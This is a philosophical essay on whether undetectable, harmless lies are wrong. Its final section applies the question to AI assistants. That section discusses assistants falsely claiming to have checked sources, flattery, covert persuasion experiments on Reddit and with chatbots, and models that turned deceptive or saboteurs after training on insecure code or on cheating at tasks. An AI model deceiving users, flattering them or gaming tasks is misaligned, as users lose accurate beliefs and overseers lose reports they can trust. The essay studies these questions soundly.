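Ross's objection succeeds against anyone who derives the ranking of outcomes solely from a list of duties. But people also have opinions about what to prefer that don't come from their opinions about what to do. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sergio can rescue only one of two groups of drowning people, and your child is in the slightly smaller one. You may think that he ought to save the larger group and that you ought to hope he saves your child. So "what I ought to prefer" doesn't just mean "what someone ought to do", and the claim that you may always bring about the outcome you ought to prefer isn't a tautology. The claim can even conflict with other things people believe. A mother might think that she ought to turn her daughter in to the police but also ought to prefer the outcome in which she doesn't, and a consequentialist has to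 say that one of these thoughts is mistaken.

Consequentialists who defend agent-relative rankings can therefore revise their beliefs about values and duties in light of each other until they fit together. A firm belief that Tom shouldn't lie may lead us to reconsider how he should rank the outcomes, and a firm belief about the ranking may lead us to reconsider a duty. This isn't circular, just as two witnesses can make each other's stories more believable even though neither story caused the other. The theory says only that the lie is wrong because of how Tom should rank the outcomes. It would be circular if it also said that the lie is bad because it is wrong.

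The theory still has to explain why Tom should rank his own lie so low. Christopher Howard objects that theories like this make the agent care about keeping his own hands clean, when the real reason not to mistreat people lies in their value. Portmore combines agent-relative consequentialism with a Kantian theory of value, which suggests an answer. Because Mara is a person, Tom has a duty to respect her, so he should prefer not to deceive her, even if five other people then deceive someone else. That preference determines how the outcomes rank for him, and the ranking makes the lie wrong. The explanation isn't circular, because it starts from the respect Tom owes Mara and not from the wrongness of lying to her.

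Ross could still ask why the explanation needs to mention how Tom should rank the outcomes. If respect for Mara rules out deceiving her, that already seems a good enough reason for him not to do it. Defenders of the ranking step answer that whenever people act intentionally, they are trying to make the world go a certain way, so their reasons for acting must come from their reasons for wanting it to go that way. That is a claim about action in general, and it is hard to see how a case about lying could settle it. But on this version of consequentialism, as on Ross's view, the explanation of why Tom shouldn't lie begins with something he owes to Mara.

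## Accepting that the lie is permissible, and doubting the intuition against it

An act-consequentialist can also reject premise 4 instead of looking for something wrong with Tom's lie. On this view, if the lie had no bad effects, Tom did nothing wrong, and people who think he wronged Mara are mistaken.

### Habits with exceptions

Peter Singer and Jan Narveson defended utilitarian views of this kind about promises in the early 1970s. Singer (1972), whom Liberman quotes, saw no need for an absolute rule. He thought it was enough for people to normally tell the truth and keep their word, with exceptions only when honesty or keeping a promise would do clear harm that outweighs the good of preserving these practices and meeting others' expectations.

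Singer mentions truth-telling as well as promises, so the view applies directly to Tom. In the ten-unit version, honesty makes the outcome ten units worse and a hidden lie doesn't damage the practice of truth-telling, so Tom should lie. In the equal version, lying and honesty have equally good outcomes. Tom would presumably tell the truth if he had Singer's habits, but he wouldn't act wrongly if he lied instead.

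Narveson (1971) thought that most people wouldn't bother to keep a promise if the other person clearly no longer cared about it. Narveson's explanation was that people think their obligation depends on the good that keeping their word would do that person and the disappointment that breaking it would cause.

Narveson is probably right about what people would do, but Ross can explain it differently. In *The Obligation to Fulfil Promises*, you promise the vicar, who is arranging a concert, that you will send your piano to the parish hall, and then you learn that the concert is off. Ross says that you needn't send it, because you both understood that the piano would serve some purpose. Most promises have unspoken conditions like this. So when people drop a promise that nobody cares about, the reason may be that it has lapsed, not that promises bind only when keeping them does some good.

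To tell these explanations apart, we need someone who still cares but will never know. Mara is one, if her question was sincere. If she had said before Tom could answer that it no longer mattered to her, her case would have been much closer to Narveson's.

### If everyone reasoned like Tom

Singer's paper replied to D. H. Hodgson, who had argued in 1967 that in a society of perfect act-utilitarians, no one could trust anything anyone said. Peped's *Summary* (2015), a course handout on the paper, sets out the argument. In such a society, people tell the truth only when doing so has the best consequences, which it usually does only if the hearer expects the truth. But the hearer has no reason to expect the truth unless she thinks the speaker has a reason to tell it. He has such a reason only if he thinks she expects it, so neither has a reason to begin with.

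Singer replied that a statement can be true in only one way but false in many. Suppose a stranger asks you which of ten buses goes to the station, and there is a 50% chance that she will believe you. If you name the right bus, she has a 50% chance of catching it. If you name a wrong one, she can catch the right bus only by disbelieving you and then picking correctly from the other nine, so her chance is less than 6%. You therefore have a reason to tell the truth even before she has any reason to trust you.

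As the handout points out, this doesn't work for questions with only two possible answers, and Mara's question is one of them. If she is as likely to disbelieve Tom as to believe him, a lie will lead her to the truth as often as an honest answer would. Singer also found it hard to imagine that perfect utilitarians would ever have a reason to lie to each other. Peped gives the counterexample of falsely telling someone that they look lovely in a hat. Utilitarians still have ordinary preferences, including about how they look, so kind lies can please them.

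Singer's remaining reply was that each true statement helps to maintain a useful practice, which gives people a reason to be truthful. But according to the handout, this reason may be very weak, because one breach does little damage to a practice, and a breach that nobody notices presumably does even less.

According to Liberman, the criticisms by Singer, Narveson and others seriously weakened Hodgson's argument. In any case, Tom doesn't live among perfect utilitarians. Mara believes him because most people she has known would have told her the truth. Hodgson's argument therefore doesn't show that Tom's lie was wrong. It does suggest that such lies work best when few people think as Tom does, so a consequentialist who approves of them may have good reason not to say so.

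### Right only in secret

Sidgwick accepted this conclusion. In a passage from *The Methods of Ethics* that appears in Pomona College's *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine*, he wrote that, on utilitarian principles, it may be right to do something in comparative secrecy that would be wrong "in the face of the world". If you can reasonably expect perfect secrecy, it may even be right to do something that you shouldn't recommend to a friend in private. Sidgwick knew that most people think secrecy can't make a bad act good. He thought utilitarians had strong reasons to let people go on thinking so, and should therefore keep fairly quiet about the view that secrecy could make an act like Tom's lie to Mara right.

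In *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), de Lazari-Radek and Singer defend this doctrine, which philosophers call esoteric morality. In one of their examples, a soldier with two small children deserts and faces a mandatory life sentence. Only one or two people whom the general trusts know what he did. The general sends him to work behind the lines and has the records destroyed. The army would fight less well if other soldiers learned that fathers of small children could desert without punishment, but as long as they don't, the children keep their father and the army is no weaker.

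De Lazari-Radek and Singer's hardest case is about a surgeon who could let a patient die during a delicate brain operation and use the organs to save four others, without anyone ever suspecting. They accept that killing the patient would be right if the secret were certain to be kept and the surgeon would never be tempted to do it again in a riskier case. They add that nobody has such certainty in practice, and that it is probably best to tell doctors, even in private, never to consider it.

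Many readers will take this as a reason to reject the theory. It also shows that an act-consequentialist can't treat Tom's lie as an isolated exception, since the same principle permits the killing. But the lie is much easier to accept than the killing, because Mara loses nothing she would ever notice.

The same paper has an example much like Tom's. Suppose we want our friends to give honest opinions of our work, but they sometimes praise it insincerely for fear of discouraging us, and we never find out. De Lazari-Radek and Singer point out that, on a desire theory of well-being, our friends' insincerity makes our lives go worse, other things being equal. Sidgwick couldn't say this, because he thought only states of consciousness have ultimate value.

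Esoteric morality also makes it hard to know what its defenders believe. Bryan Caplan, who debated Singer about giving to the poor, noticed that Singer now asked people for about 10% of their income instead of everything they could spare. In *Singer and the Noble Lie*, Caplan argues that Singer still holds the stricter view and is hiding it because it puts people off. That may be unfair, and Singer has openly discussed the reasons for asking for less, writing in a 2002 book that if a very demanding morality would lead to worse results, we should advocate a less demanding one. But Singer can't clear up the suspicion just by denying it, since someone hiding the stricter view would deny it too.

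### Whether morality has to be public

Some philosophers reject esoteric morality because they think moral rules have to be public. For Bernard Gert, morality is a system that everyone it applies to understands. De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that this uses a definition to settle a real moral question, whether an act can be right if it has the best results only while it stays secret. They do accept that anyone who acts in secret must be willing to let others do the same thing, also in secret, in similar circumstances. Tom could probably meet this condition. He would have to accept Mara telling him a similar lie if he had been the one dying, and plenty of people say they wouldn't mind that.

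Hooker thinks that the kind of secrecy Sidgwick recommended is wrong even when it does the most good. In *Publicity in morality* (2010), he defends the requirement that moral rules be suitable for teaching, public recognition and justifying your behaviour to others. He holds that a genius living among a million people who can understand only very simple rules should follow the same rules they do, unless this would lead to disaster.

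De Lazari-Radek and Singer use the exception for disasters against him. Suppose these people are defending their country against a ruthless neighbour. They have learned to stay at their posts until ordered to retreat, because if they used their own judgement they would run at the first sign of danger. The genius correctly sees that resistance is hopeless and escapes. A television reporter then asks why he left when the others stayed. If he explains that the rule has an exception, nobody will follow it in future and the country may fall. To prevent that disaster, he may have to make up a story.

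The example shows that Hooker can't always rule out secrecy. But an honest answer to Mara wouldn't have caused a disaster, so Hooker can still condemn Tom's lie.

Cholbi (2020), in *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality*, thinks that consequentialists can answer most of the familiar objections. For example, they can say that it isn't unfair to keep people ignorant of the true standard if nobody blames them for failing to meet it. Cholbi proposes a different objection. A moral theory implies that certain people should bear certain burdens, and whether a burden is justified depends partly on whether those who bear it could reasonably accept it. People can't judge this if the theory is hidden from them. In Mara's case, this objection applies only if the lie burdened her. A hedonist will say that it didn't, and a critic will say that being deceived by her brother was a burden, so the objection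 doesn't settle their disagreement.

These objections are all to hiding the theory, and an act-consequentialist can approve of Tom's lie without hiding it. Singer and Narveson, for example, published their views on promises. A consequentialist who says openly that hidden, harmless lies are permissible risks encouraging too many lies, but isn't deceiving anyone about morality.

### Where the intuition comes from

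Someone who says that Tom did nothing wrong still has to explain why so many people disagree. Hare answered that they have a habit of honesty that is worth keeping. De Lazari-Radek and Singer go a little further and say that their readers ought to feel that something is wrong with esoteric morality, because it is good for the public to reject it. But this explanation would work just as well for a false theory, since anyone with a repugnant doctrine could add that people ought to find it repugnant.

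A better argument is that we learned to condemn lying from lies that were discovered. Parents catch their children lying, and friends compare stories. Nobody can remember being deceived by a lie they never discovered, so everything people know about being deceived comes from the lies they did discover. A feeling learned this way might well persist when we think about Tom, even if nothing in his case justifies it.

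But people also learn about lying by doing it. Almost everyone has told a lie that nobody discovered and that seemed to have no consequences. Some still think, years later, that they shouldn't have told it. They can't be certain that the other person never suspected anything, but they have experience of cases much like Tom's.

Doubts about where a belief came from also apply to both sides. De Lazari-Radek and Singer don't trust the moral convictions of the general public, because prejudice, false religious beliefs and millions of years of evolution have shaped those convictions. Liberman points out that utilitarians probably rely on intuitions too, for instance about whether doing harm is worse than allowing it. Irrelevant influences may also have shaped the belief that we should always do the most good.

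### Whether people believe that nobody was harmed

Readers may also fail to take in the stipulations, and still partly expect something to come of Tom's lie after reading that nothing did. If so, they are judging a different, more harmful lie, and an act-consequentialist can agree with their verdict on it.

Some psychological experiments support this suspicion. In five studies reported in *The Myth of Harmless Wrongs in Moral Cognition* (2014), Kurt Gray, Chelsea Schein and Adrian Ward found that people tend to see victims even in supposedly victimless wrongs, and that thinking about such acts automatically brings harm to mind. This suggests that even careful readers may be affected. However, they studied acts such as masturbation, not lies.

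The result is also harder to apply to lying than it looks, because "victim" can mean someone who was harmed or someone who was wronged. Critics of consequentialism think Mara was wronged. If subjects called her a victim, they might be imagining some harm to her, or they might just be agreeing with Ross.

Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman examined a more famous story in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (2015). A brother and sister, both adults, sleep together once, use contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Psychologists had used the story to argue that people condemn harmless acts without being able to say why. Royzman and colleagues found that many subjects didn't believe the act would be harmless. Others thought it was wrong to break a moral norm whether or not anyone got hurt. Once the researchers excluded both groups, little evidence remained that people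 were condemning the siblings for no reason.

Cillian McHugh and colleagues challenged this in *Reasons or Rationalizations* (2020). They argued that ticking a box next to a reason doesn't show that it was your reason. When they counted a reason only if people had also mentioned it themselves, they again found people who condemned the siblings but admitted they couldn't justify doing so. In two further studies, few people applied their reasons about harm consistently to other situations. So disbelief explains some of the condemnation, but it isn't clear how much.

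In *Community Standards of Deception* (2022), Emma Levine found that people tend to think deception is ethical, and to want to be deceived themselves, when it prevents unnecessary harm. That fits the case of the dying woman who asks about her badly injured son, and it should make critics careful about claiming that everybody objects to kind lies. But Tom's lie doesn't prevent any harm in the equal version, so Levine's finding gives no reason to expect that people would approve of it.

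An experiment on the objection itself would need to tell some subjects that the hearer found out and others that she never did, then ask whether they believed what they were told, whether the lie made her life worse, and whether it wronged her. If those who fully believed the story saw nothing wrong with the lie, critics could no longer say that ordinary people agree with premise 4. If most of them still thought that the lie wronged her, consequentialists couldn't attribute the intuition to disbelief. Neither result would prove whether the lie was wrong, because a majority can be mistaken.

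### One unit in a thousand

Carson complained that nobody can judge consequences finely enough to tell 1,000 units of good from 1,001, as Ross's numerical cases require. Norcross (2011), whom Liberman quotes, makes the related point that it is hard to describe a more realistic case in detail so that breaking the promise obviously has better consequences and is also obviously wrong. The same is true of lies. If we add enough detail to make it plain that Tom's lie did more good than honesty would have, for instance by having it spare Mara a night of misery, many people will stop thinking that it was wrong.

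The equal version largely avoids this difficulty, because the critic doesn't need to know exactly how the consequences compare. If you think Tom shouldn't lie whether lying would turn out one unit better or one unit worse than honesty, you don't need to know which it is. An act-consequentialist does, because on that theory the lie is required if it turns out one unit better and forbidden if it turns out one unit worse. People who are confident that Tom shouldn't lie, but have no idea which option has better consequences, can't be basing their confidence on that comparison.

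The consequentialist can answer that people who judge the lie wrong may be relying on a rule of thumb, since lies usually do more harm than good. That would explain why they are confident before they hear the stipulations, but not why they remain confident afterwards, unless they don't believe the stipulations.

### Convictions as data

Ross thought that moral philosophy can start only from what thoughtful people believe after reflection. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, he calls these convictions "the data of ethics" and compares them to the sense-perceptions on which a science depends. Scientists reject some perceptions as illusions, but only because they conflict with more accurate ones. Similarly, Ross would give up a moral conviction only if it conflicted with others that stood up better to reflection. He also distinguished the basic convictions, which he thought we know to be true,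 from fallible opinions about whether particular institutions do good or harm.

He knew that some of his examples were artificial. In *The Obligation to Fulfil Promises*, he says he doesn't need them himself, because he finds it obvious even in ordinary cases that we have a duty to keep promises. He uses them for theorists who deny this, since removing the other considerations isolates the point in dispute. This seems a good reason. To find out whether a drug or the bed rest that usually goes with it is curing people, you have to look at patients who take the drug without the bed rest. Similarly, when a lie also hurts somebody, we can't tell whether we object to the lie or to the hurt.

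The drawback is that people have less practice in judging such cases. Ross's comparison with perception helps the consequentialist here, because our eyes are most likely to mislead us in unfamiliar conditions. But on Ross's method, a consequentialist who says that an intuition might be an illusion also needs a conviction that survives reflection better. The obvious candidate is the principle that it can't be wrong to do what has the best results. Ross reported that he had genuinely tried to give up his belief about promises in favour of that principle and couldn't. Singer, whom Liberman quotes, says that a genuine act-utilitarian will give up ordinary convictions instead, and that unusual cases can never move anyone who is more confident of the principle.

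Liberman expects arguments from cases to stay deadlocked for this reason, and thinks it is more useful to examine the disagreements behind them, such as whether a promise gives the other person a right. But she thinks concrete cases are more reliable than abstract ones, because people fill in an abstract case with their own theories and guesses. This is why she tells the story of Alyssa, who promises Brendan that she will post a bad review of their airline.

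A small change turns the story into one about lying. Suppose Brendan asks, while they are still waiting on the tarmac, whether she has posted the review. She hasn't and doesn't intend to, but she says yes, and he believes her. The lie takes no more effort than the truth, he never looks for the review, and they never meet again. Many people will feel that she has done him a small wrong on top of breaking her promise.

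Liberman admits that reactions may be unclear when so little is at stake, and some readers will feel nothing about Alyssa's lie. Tom's lie is a better test in one respect, because Mara cares about the answer even though nothing depends on it. But because she cares, it is also easier to suspect that readers who condemn Tom are still imagining how hurt she would have been.

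## AI deceptions that users would never detect

Tom lied once to one person, whereas an AI assistant can give the same false answer to millions of people, each of whom sees only their own conversation. Many of these falsehoods will never be discovered, so a situation that philosophers had to stipulate now arises in ordinary use.

### Hidden falsehoods and harmless ones

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether a museum opens on Mondays. The assistant replies that it checked the museum's website and that the museum is closed. It never opened the website, but its answer happens to be correct. The user now has a true belief about the museum and a harmless false belief about where the answer came from. If the museum had been open, the user would have missed a day out and might never have known. The false claim to have checked is equally hard to detect in both cases, but it does harm only when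 the answer is wrong.

The harm done by insincere praise varies in the same way. An assistant that calls a clumsy poem beautiful may do no harm if the poet writes only for pleasure, but a good deal if the poet is about to pay for 2,000 printed copies. Sometimes the harm falls on a third person. In the experiment behind *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,800 people who had been in a dispute discussed it with a chatbot instructed to treat their conduct as reasonable. The researchers then asked how right they felt and whether they meant to repair things. Some participants saw a banner warning that the chatbot was sycophantic. The warning changed what they thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them, so exposing a deception doesn't always undo its effects.

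A chatbot can hide its aim of persuading users while making only true statements. Knowing that aim affects how people respond. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot argued for one of 60 British policy positions. Some participants first saw a card disclosing the chatbot's persuasive purpose and exact instructions, and disclosing the purpose made the chatbot less persuasive.

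### The secret accounts on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested covert AI persuasion on users of ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The users didn't know they were in a study. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed an archive of 1,532 AI-written comments from 33 accounts, which the forum's moderators later released. For each post, the Zurich researchers' system generated 16 candidate replies, used a language model to pick the best, and posted it after a random delay. To personalise some replies, the researchers used other models to guess the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts.

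In 42.9% of the comments, the supposed author claimed a personal identity or experience. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that one account posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor, and another as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum in April.

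The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but defended the study. They said disclosure would have made the study impossible, the subject was important, and they had read every comment to make sure it wasn't harmful. The university replied to the moderators that the risks, such as trauma, were minimal, but it gave the principal investigator a formal warning. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* adds that the university's ethics committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, and that the researchers eventually decided not to publish.

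Some critics answered the university by pointing to the experiment's consequences. Sara Gilbert, who directs a research lab at Cornell, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could do its job if they didn't. But that loss of trust came from the announcement. If only the loss of trust made the experiment wrong, then the moderators did most of the damage by telling people about it, and should have kept quiet unless exposure deterred later experiments. One moderator's complaint avoids this odd result, because it would have been just as true if nobody had ever found out. The moderator objected that the accounts had made claims about themselves that were "manifestly untrue", and that the researchers had manipulated members without asking anyone first.

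The experiment isn't a pure case of harmless deception, because users spent time answering people who didn't exist, and some said that a comment had changed their mind. A defender could also point out that everyone on the forum had asked for opposing arguments, though they hadn't asked to hear them from invented rape victims.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

The covert persuasion in a later experiment came closer to having no effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

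| | Shift in attitudes, in standard deviations | Shift on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The researchers conclude that survey experiments, which put people into persuasive conversations they might never have chosen, probably overstate the danger to democracy.

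Most people would say that the covert group has more to complain about than the group that had the open conversation. But if deception wrongs people in proportion to how far it moves their beliefs, the open group has much more to complain about. Everyone in the open group could see that the chatbot was trying to change their mind, and could discount what it said. People in the covert group thought they were using an assistant, while it was also working for someone else. Korsgaard's explanation of the false promise to repay $50 fits them better than it fits Mara, because their case involves a project that they had no chance to refuse.

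A consequentialist has two reasonable replies. The first is that small average effects add up, since one percentage point among 100 million users is a million people, enough to decide a close vote. That is a good reason to forbid large-scale covert persuasion, but it gives no special complaint to the great majority whose views stayed the same. The second is that nobody knew beforehand how small the effect would be, so the covert group faced a real risk of manipulation. That reply gets weaker once the results are out. Suppose a company reads them and secretly tries the same persuasion on a thousand paying customers, on a question that nobody will ever vote on. Unlike the people in the experiment, these customers never joined a study. The company has good reason to expect almost no effect, but its customers would still seem to have a complaint.

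Ross's account covers this only in part. If a customer asks whether the assistant favours one side and it says no, that is a false answer to a sincere question, like Tom's. If the customer never asks, the assistant may have made no false statement, and the complaint has to rest on deception or misuse of trust.

### How often people miss a false answer

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave people two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. Participants answered, discussed some of the questions with a language model for up to five minutes each, and answered again. For some participants the model always argued for the right answer, and for others it always argued for the wrong one. When participants learned after each conversation whether their final answer was correct, they followed the accurate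 model 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the inaccurate model persuaded them 48% of the time and the accurate one 38%.

People did learn to distrust a bad adviser, but only when something outside the conversation showed them its mistakes. In principle, they could have worked out these answers themselves. A claim to have checked a website is even harder for the user to verify.

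Being misled may even increase people's trust in AI. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The model argued either for the theory or against it. Those who heard the case for the theory rated the model as more informative and reported more trust in AI than those who heard the case against. A calculation of a lie's expected value would then have to count the effect on trust as a small gain for as long as the deception lasted. Later corrections reversed the effect on belief, but somebody has to know that a correction is needed. Both experiments measured persuasion, so they are only indirect evidence of how many people would notice a lie.

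### Who does the lying

A system without beliefs can't lie. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) say that whether current models have the mental states lying requires is an open question for people who study their inner workings. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) urge caution, comparing research on AI scheming to the attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, when researchers relied on anecdotes and read too much into the animals' behavior. A model may falsely write "I checked the website" only because people who answer such questions usually write something similar.

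The Reddit case doesn't depend on any of this. The researchers read each comment before posting it and knew that no Black man or rape victim had written it. They used a model to draft the words, but they deceived people in the ordinary sense.

It is harder to judge whether an AI's output is deceptive when no human reads it. *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney 2024) defines deception by its effect on the person who hears the statement. A statement is deceptive if it leads people away from the beliefs they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, with all the relevant information and enough time to think. Neither the system's intentions nor the statement's literal truth matters. For example, a politician who says that some people may have to pay more tax, knowing that everyone will, deceives without saying anything false.

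The definition applies to one question at a time. The assistant's answer about the museum is deceptive about whether the assistant checked, but not about whether the museum is open, because a fully informed user would also think it was closed. The definition doesn't require the user to act on the belief or suffer from it, so harmless falsehoods count.

Other definitions exclude these deceptions. *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, a long survey of the field, also defines deception without referring to intentions, but it requires the deceived person to do something that benefits or could benefit the system. According to Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, the European Union's AI Act prohibits deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. Berger (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI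 Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, objects that definitions based on behaviour, including Tarsney's, count simple cases that hardly deserve to be called deception. Berger instead requires the system to have states that work like beliefs and desires. It must in effect believe that something is false, want the user to believe it, and produce the statement for that reason.

| Standard | Does a harmless false claim to have checked count as deception? |
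|---|---|
| Tarsney | Yes, because a fully informed user wouldn't believe it |
| Berger | Only if the system in effect believes it didn't check and wants the user to think it did |
| *AI Deception* | Only if the user then does something that could benefit the system, such as giving it a high rating |
| EU AI Act, as Starace and colleagues describe it | The ban doesn't apply, because there is no significant harm |

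Tarsney's definition seems the most useful for setting standards, because an outsider can apply it without determining what goes on inside a model. But it treats a sincere error and a calculated falsehood alike, as the desire theory did with Tom and the brother who honestly confused two manuscripts. We can use it to show that a user was misled, but to show that someone wronged the user, we still need to find a person or company that owed the user better.

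The obvious candidate is the developer. Ross thought that people undertake not to lie by entering into conversation, and it is hard to see a program as undertaking anything. A company that offers the public an assistant and advertises it as a source of answers has done something much more like giving its word. Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, also look to the designer, and count a humanlike design as deceptive even if the designer didn't mean it to be. No employee knows about the museum or what the assistant claimed. But if the company trained its assistant on ratings from people who liked hearing that it had checked, and knew that this would produce false claims, the user can fairly complain about the company. If the company could not have foreseen the problem, the complaint is much weaker.

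### A hundred million conversations

Suppose a comforting falsehood has a 1 in 100,000 chance of discovery. That risk would be negligible for Tom, but if an assistant tells the same falsehood in 100 million conversations, the expected number of discoveries is 1,000. If the conversations were independent, the chance that nobody ever finds out would be effectively zero. In practice they aren't independent, because the same training produced every answer, so one person who compares a few conversations may expose all of them.

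Those 1,000 discoveries don't by themselves show that the policy is bad. With the figures from Tom's case, each falsehood gains 10 units and each discovery does 400 units of harm. The policy gains a billion units and loses 400,000, so it is as attractive per conversation as a single lie with the same odds of discovery. But some of those 1,000 people will tell others, and then all 100 million users have reason to doubt the kind things the assistant has told them. If the doubt harms each of them by more than about 10 units, the policy does more harm than good. A lie that is safe in one conversation can therefore be unsafe as a policy if one user's discovery also affects users who discovered nothing.

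This argument is better than Pickard-Cambridge's because a developer's decision about how to train an assistant determines what happens in all of its conversations, whereas one person's broken promise doesn't make everyone else break theirs. An act-consequentialist can therefore count the general loss of trust among the effects of a single act.

Counting expected discoveries across all 100 million conversations still doesn't give the 99,999,000 users who never discover the deception a complaint of their own. The critic can also lower the chance of discovery again. If it is one in a billion per conversation, the expected number of discoveries is 0.1, and the policy looks safe. The developer who keeps the records can also make discovery less likely by hiding them, much as Tom does by reading the first and last chapters before his visit, though hiding the records is worse.

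### Whether dishonesty spreads

A deployed model normally has fixed weights, the numbers that determine its responses, so lying to one user doesn't make it more likely to deceive the next. The stipulation that Tom's lie leaves his character unchanged is hard to believe, but the equivalent is normal for a deployed model. Training does change the weights, though, and experiments on training support Mill's worry that lying damages the liar's character.

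Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws and didn't mention them. On selected questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. In a 2026 article in *Nature*, the same group reported rates as high as 50% in some models. The trained GPT-4o also behaved deceptively in other tests. *LLMs Learn to Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) looked at honesty in particular. In its experiments, mixing bad examples into otherwise ordinary training data reduced honest behaviour by more than 20%, even when they made up only 1% of the data.

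These results give a developer a much stronger reason to avoid training on dishonest examples than Tom had for worrying about his habits. Even a small chance that dishonesty will spread matters when a model has millions of conversations a day.

But what a model generalises from its training may depend on how the examples present the behaviour. Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same flawed code in conversations where the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class on security. That model didn't become broadly misaligned. Later in 2025, Anthropic researchers found that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also engaged in sabotage and deception elsewhere, but much less so when the training instructions had said that cheating was acceptable. None of these experiments trained a model only on kind, harmless lies, but they suggest that comforting falsehoods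 a user has asked for may be safer to train on than ones the user thinks are sincere.

As in Tom's case, the character reply is only about people whom later lies might harm, not about the person who hears this one.

### Relying on what nobody can check

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) uses the term "process harm" for harm that lies in how a system influences someone. It holds that deception always does such harm because it always bypasses a person's capacity for rational decision-making. "Always" is too strong if it means that every deception spoils a decision, since the user who asked about the museum made no decision based on the false claim. It is more plausible if forming a belief about whom to rely on is itself something a rational person wants to do well.

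Tarsney says he trusts navigation apps so blindly when driving that one could easily send him past particular billboards or restaurants. He would still arrive, perhaps at the same time, like Pallikkathayil's traveller to Pittsburgh. As people hand more errands to AI assistants, the assistants could steer more of their lives in this way without anything turning out worse.

An ordinary user can look up a museum's hours but usually can't learn what a model did before it answered except by asking it or its developer. Mara depended on Tom in the same way. Tarsney's remedy is "extreme transparency", which would require anyone who publishes AI-generated content to disclose the model, the prompt and the full unedited output. The card that showed people a chatbot's exact instructions came close to this and weakened the persuasion. The warning about flattery didn't weaken the flattery's influence,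 so disclosure seems to protect people's control over their beliefs only in some cases.

A consequentialist can count users' loss of control as a harm. An assistant that deceives many users causes more of this harm, but the benefits of its comforting falsehoods grow at the same rate. The number of users alone is therefore no reason to think that control matters more than comfort.

### What developers tell their models

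In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing the character and conduct it wants from its model Claude. Anthropic wants Claude to be more honest than many people expect themselves to be, and to avoid even white lies, such as telling a friend that you love a gift you dislike. Claude may decline to give an opinion, and may choose what to emphasise out of compassion, but it should basically never lie to or actively deceive the people it talks to. Lying isn't among the constitution's absolute prohibitions, but Anthropic wants Claude to treat it almost as if it were.

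The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, set a default rule against misleading the user. The rule covers making intentionally untrue statements and deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. A user can lift it by explicit instruction, but a business that builds a product on the model can't unless the user has agreed, for example by signing up for a game that involves bluffing. OpenAI has a separate rule against flattering users, so false praise for a poem falls under both rules.

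Both sets of rules, as written, would cover an undetectable and harmless lie, because neither makes an exception for lies that stay hidden. But some of the reasons behind the rules don't apply to such a lie. OpenAI objects to flattery because it erodes trust, and undetected flattery may not. Anthropic says Claude talks to so many people that it is in an "unusually repeated game", in which a lie that seems ethical on its own could badly damage trust later. This argument from 100 million conversations fails when the chance of discovery is low enough.

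Anthropic also appeals to people's agency and their ability to reason for themselves, which gives a reason against deception even if nobody discovers it. A useful test in its constitution is that something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing people in ways it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. The covert chatbot in the eight-week experiment fails this test even though it hardly changed anyone's mind. On Ross's theory, publishing such rules also strengthens the case against a company if its AI deceives users, because an explicit promise binds more than an implied one.

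Tarsney gives some reasons to hold an assistant to a stricter rule than most people would apply to Tom, even though this may seem unfair. People tolerate mild deception from each other because they expect it, understand roughly how other people think, and are about equally good at deceiving. None of this holds reliably between a person and an AI system. Tarsney also quotes an argument by Owain Evans and colleagues that AI systems could probably meet higher standards than people can, and that protecting a system's right to lie may matter less than protecting a person's.

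### Kind falsehoods that users want

Following the strict rule can cause distress that a lie would prevent. Suppose a widow asks whether her husband would have lived if she had called the ambulance an hour earlier. He probably would have, and she has no decision left to make. Many people would lie to her and, if Levine is right, would want the same done for them. An assistant that follows the strict rule can truthfully tell her that she couldn't have known, and it can decline to guess. But if she presses for an answer, she may take a refusal as confirmation of what she feared.

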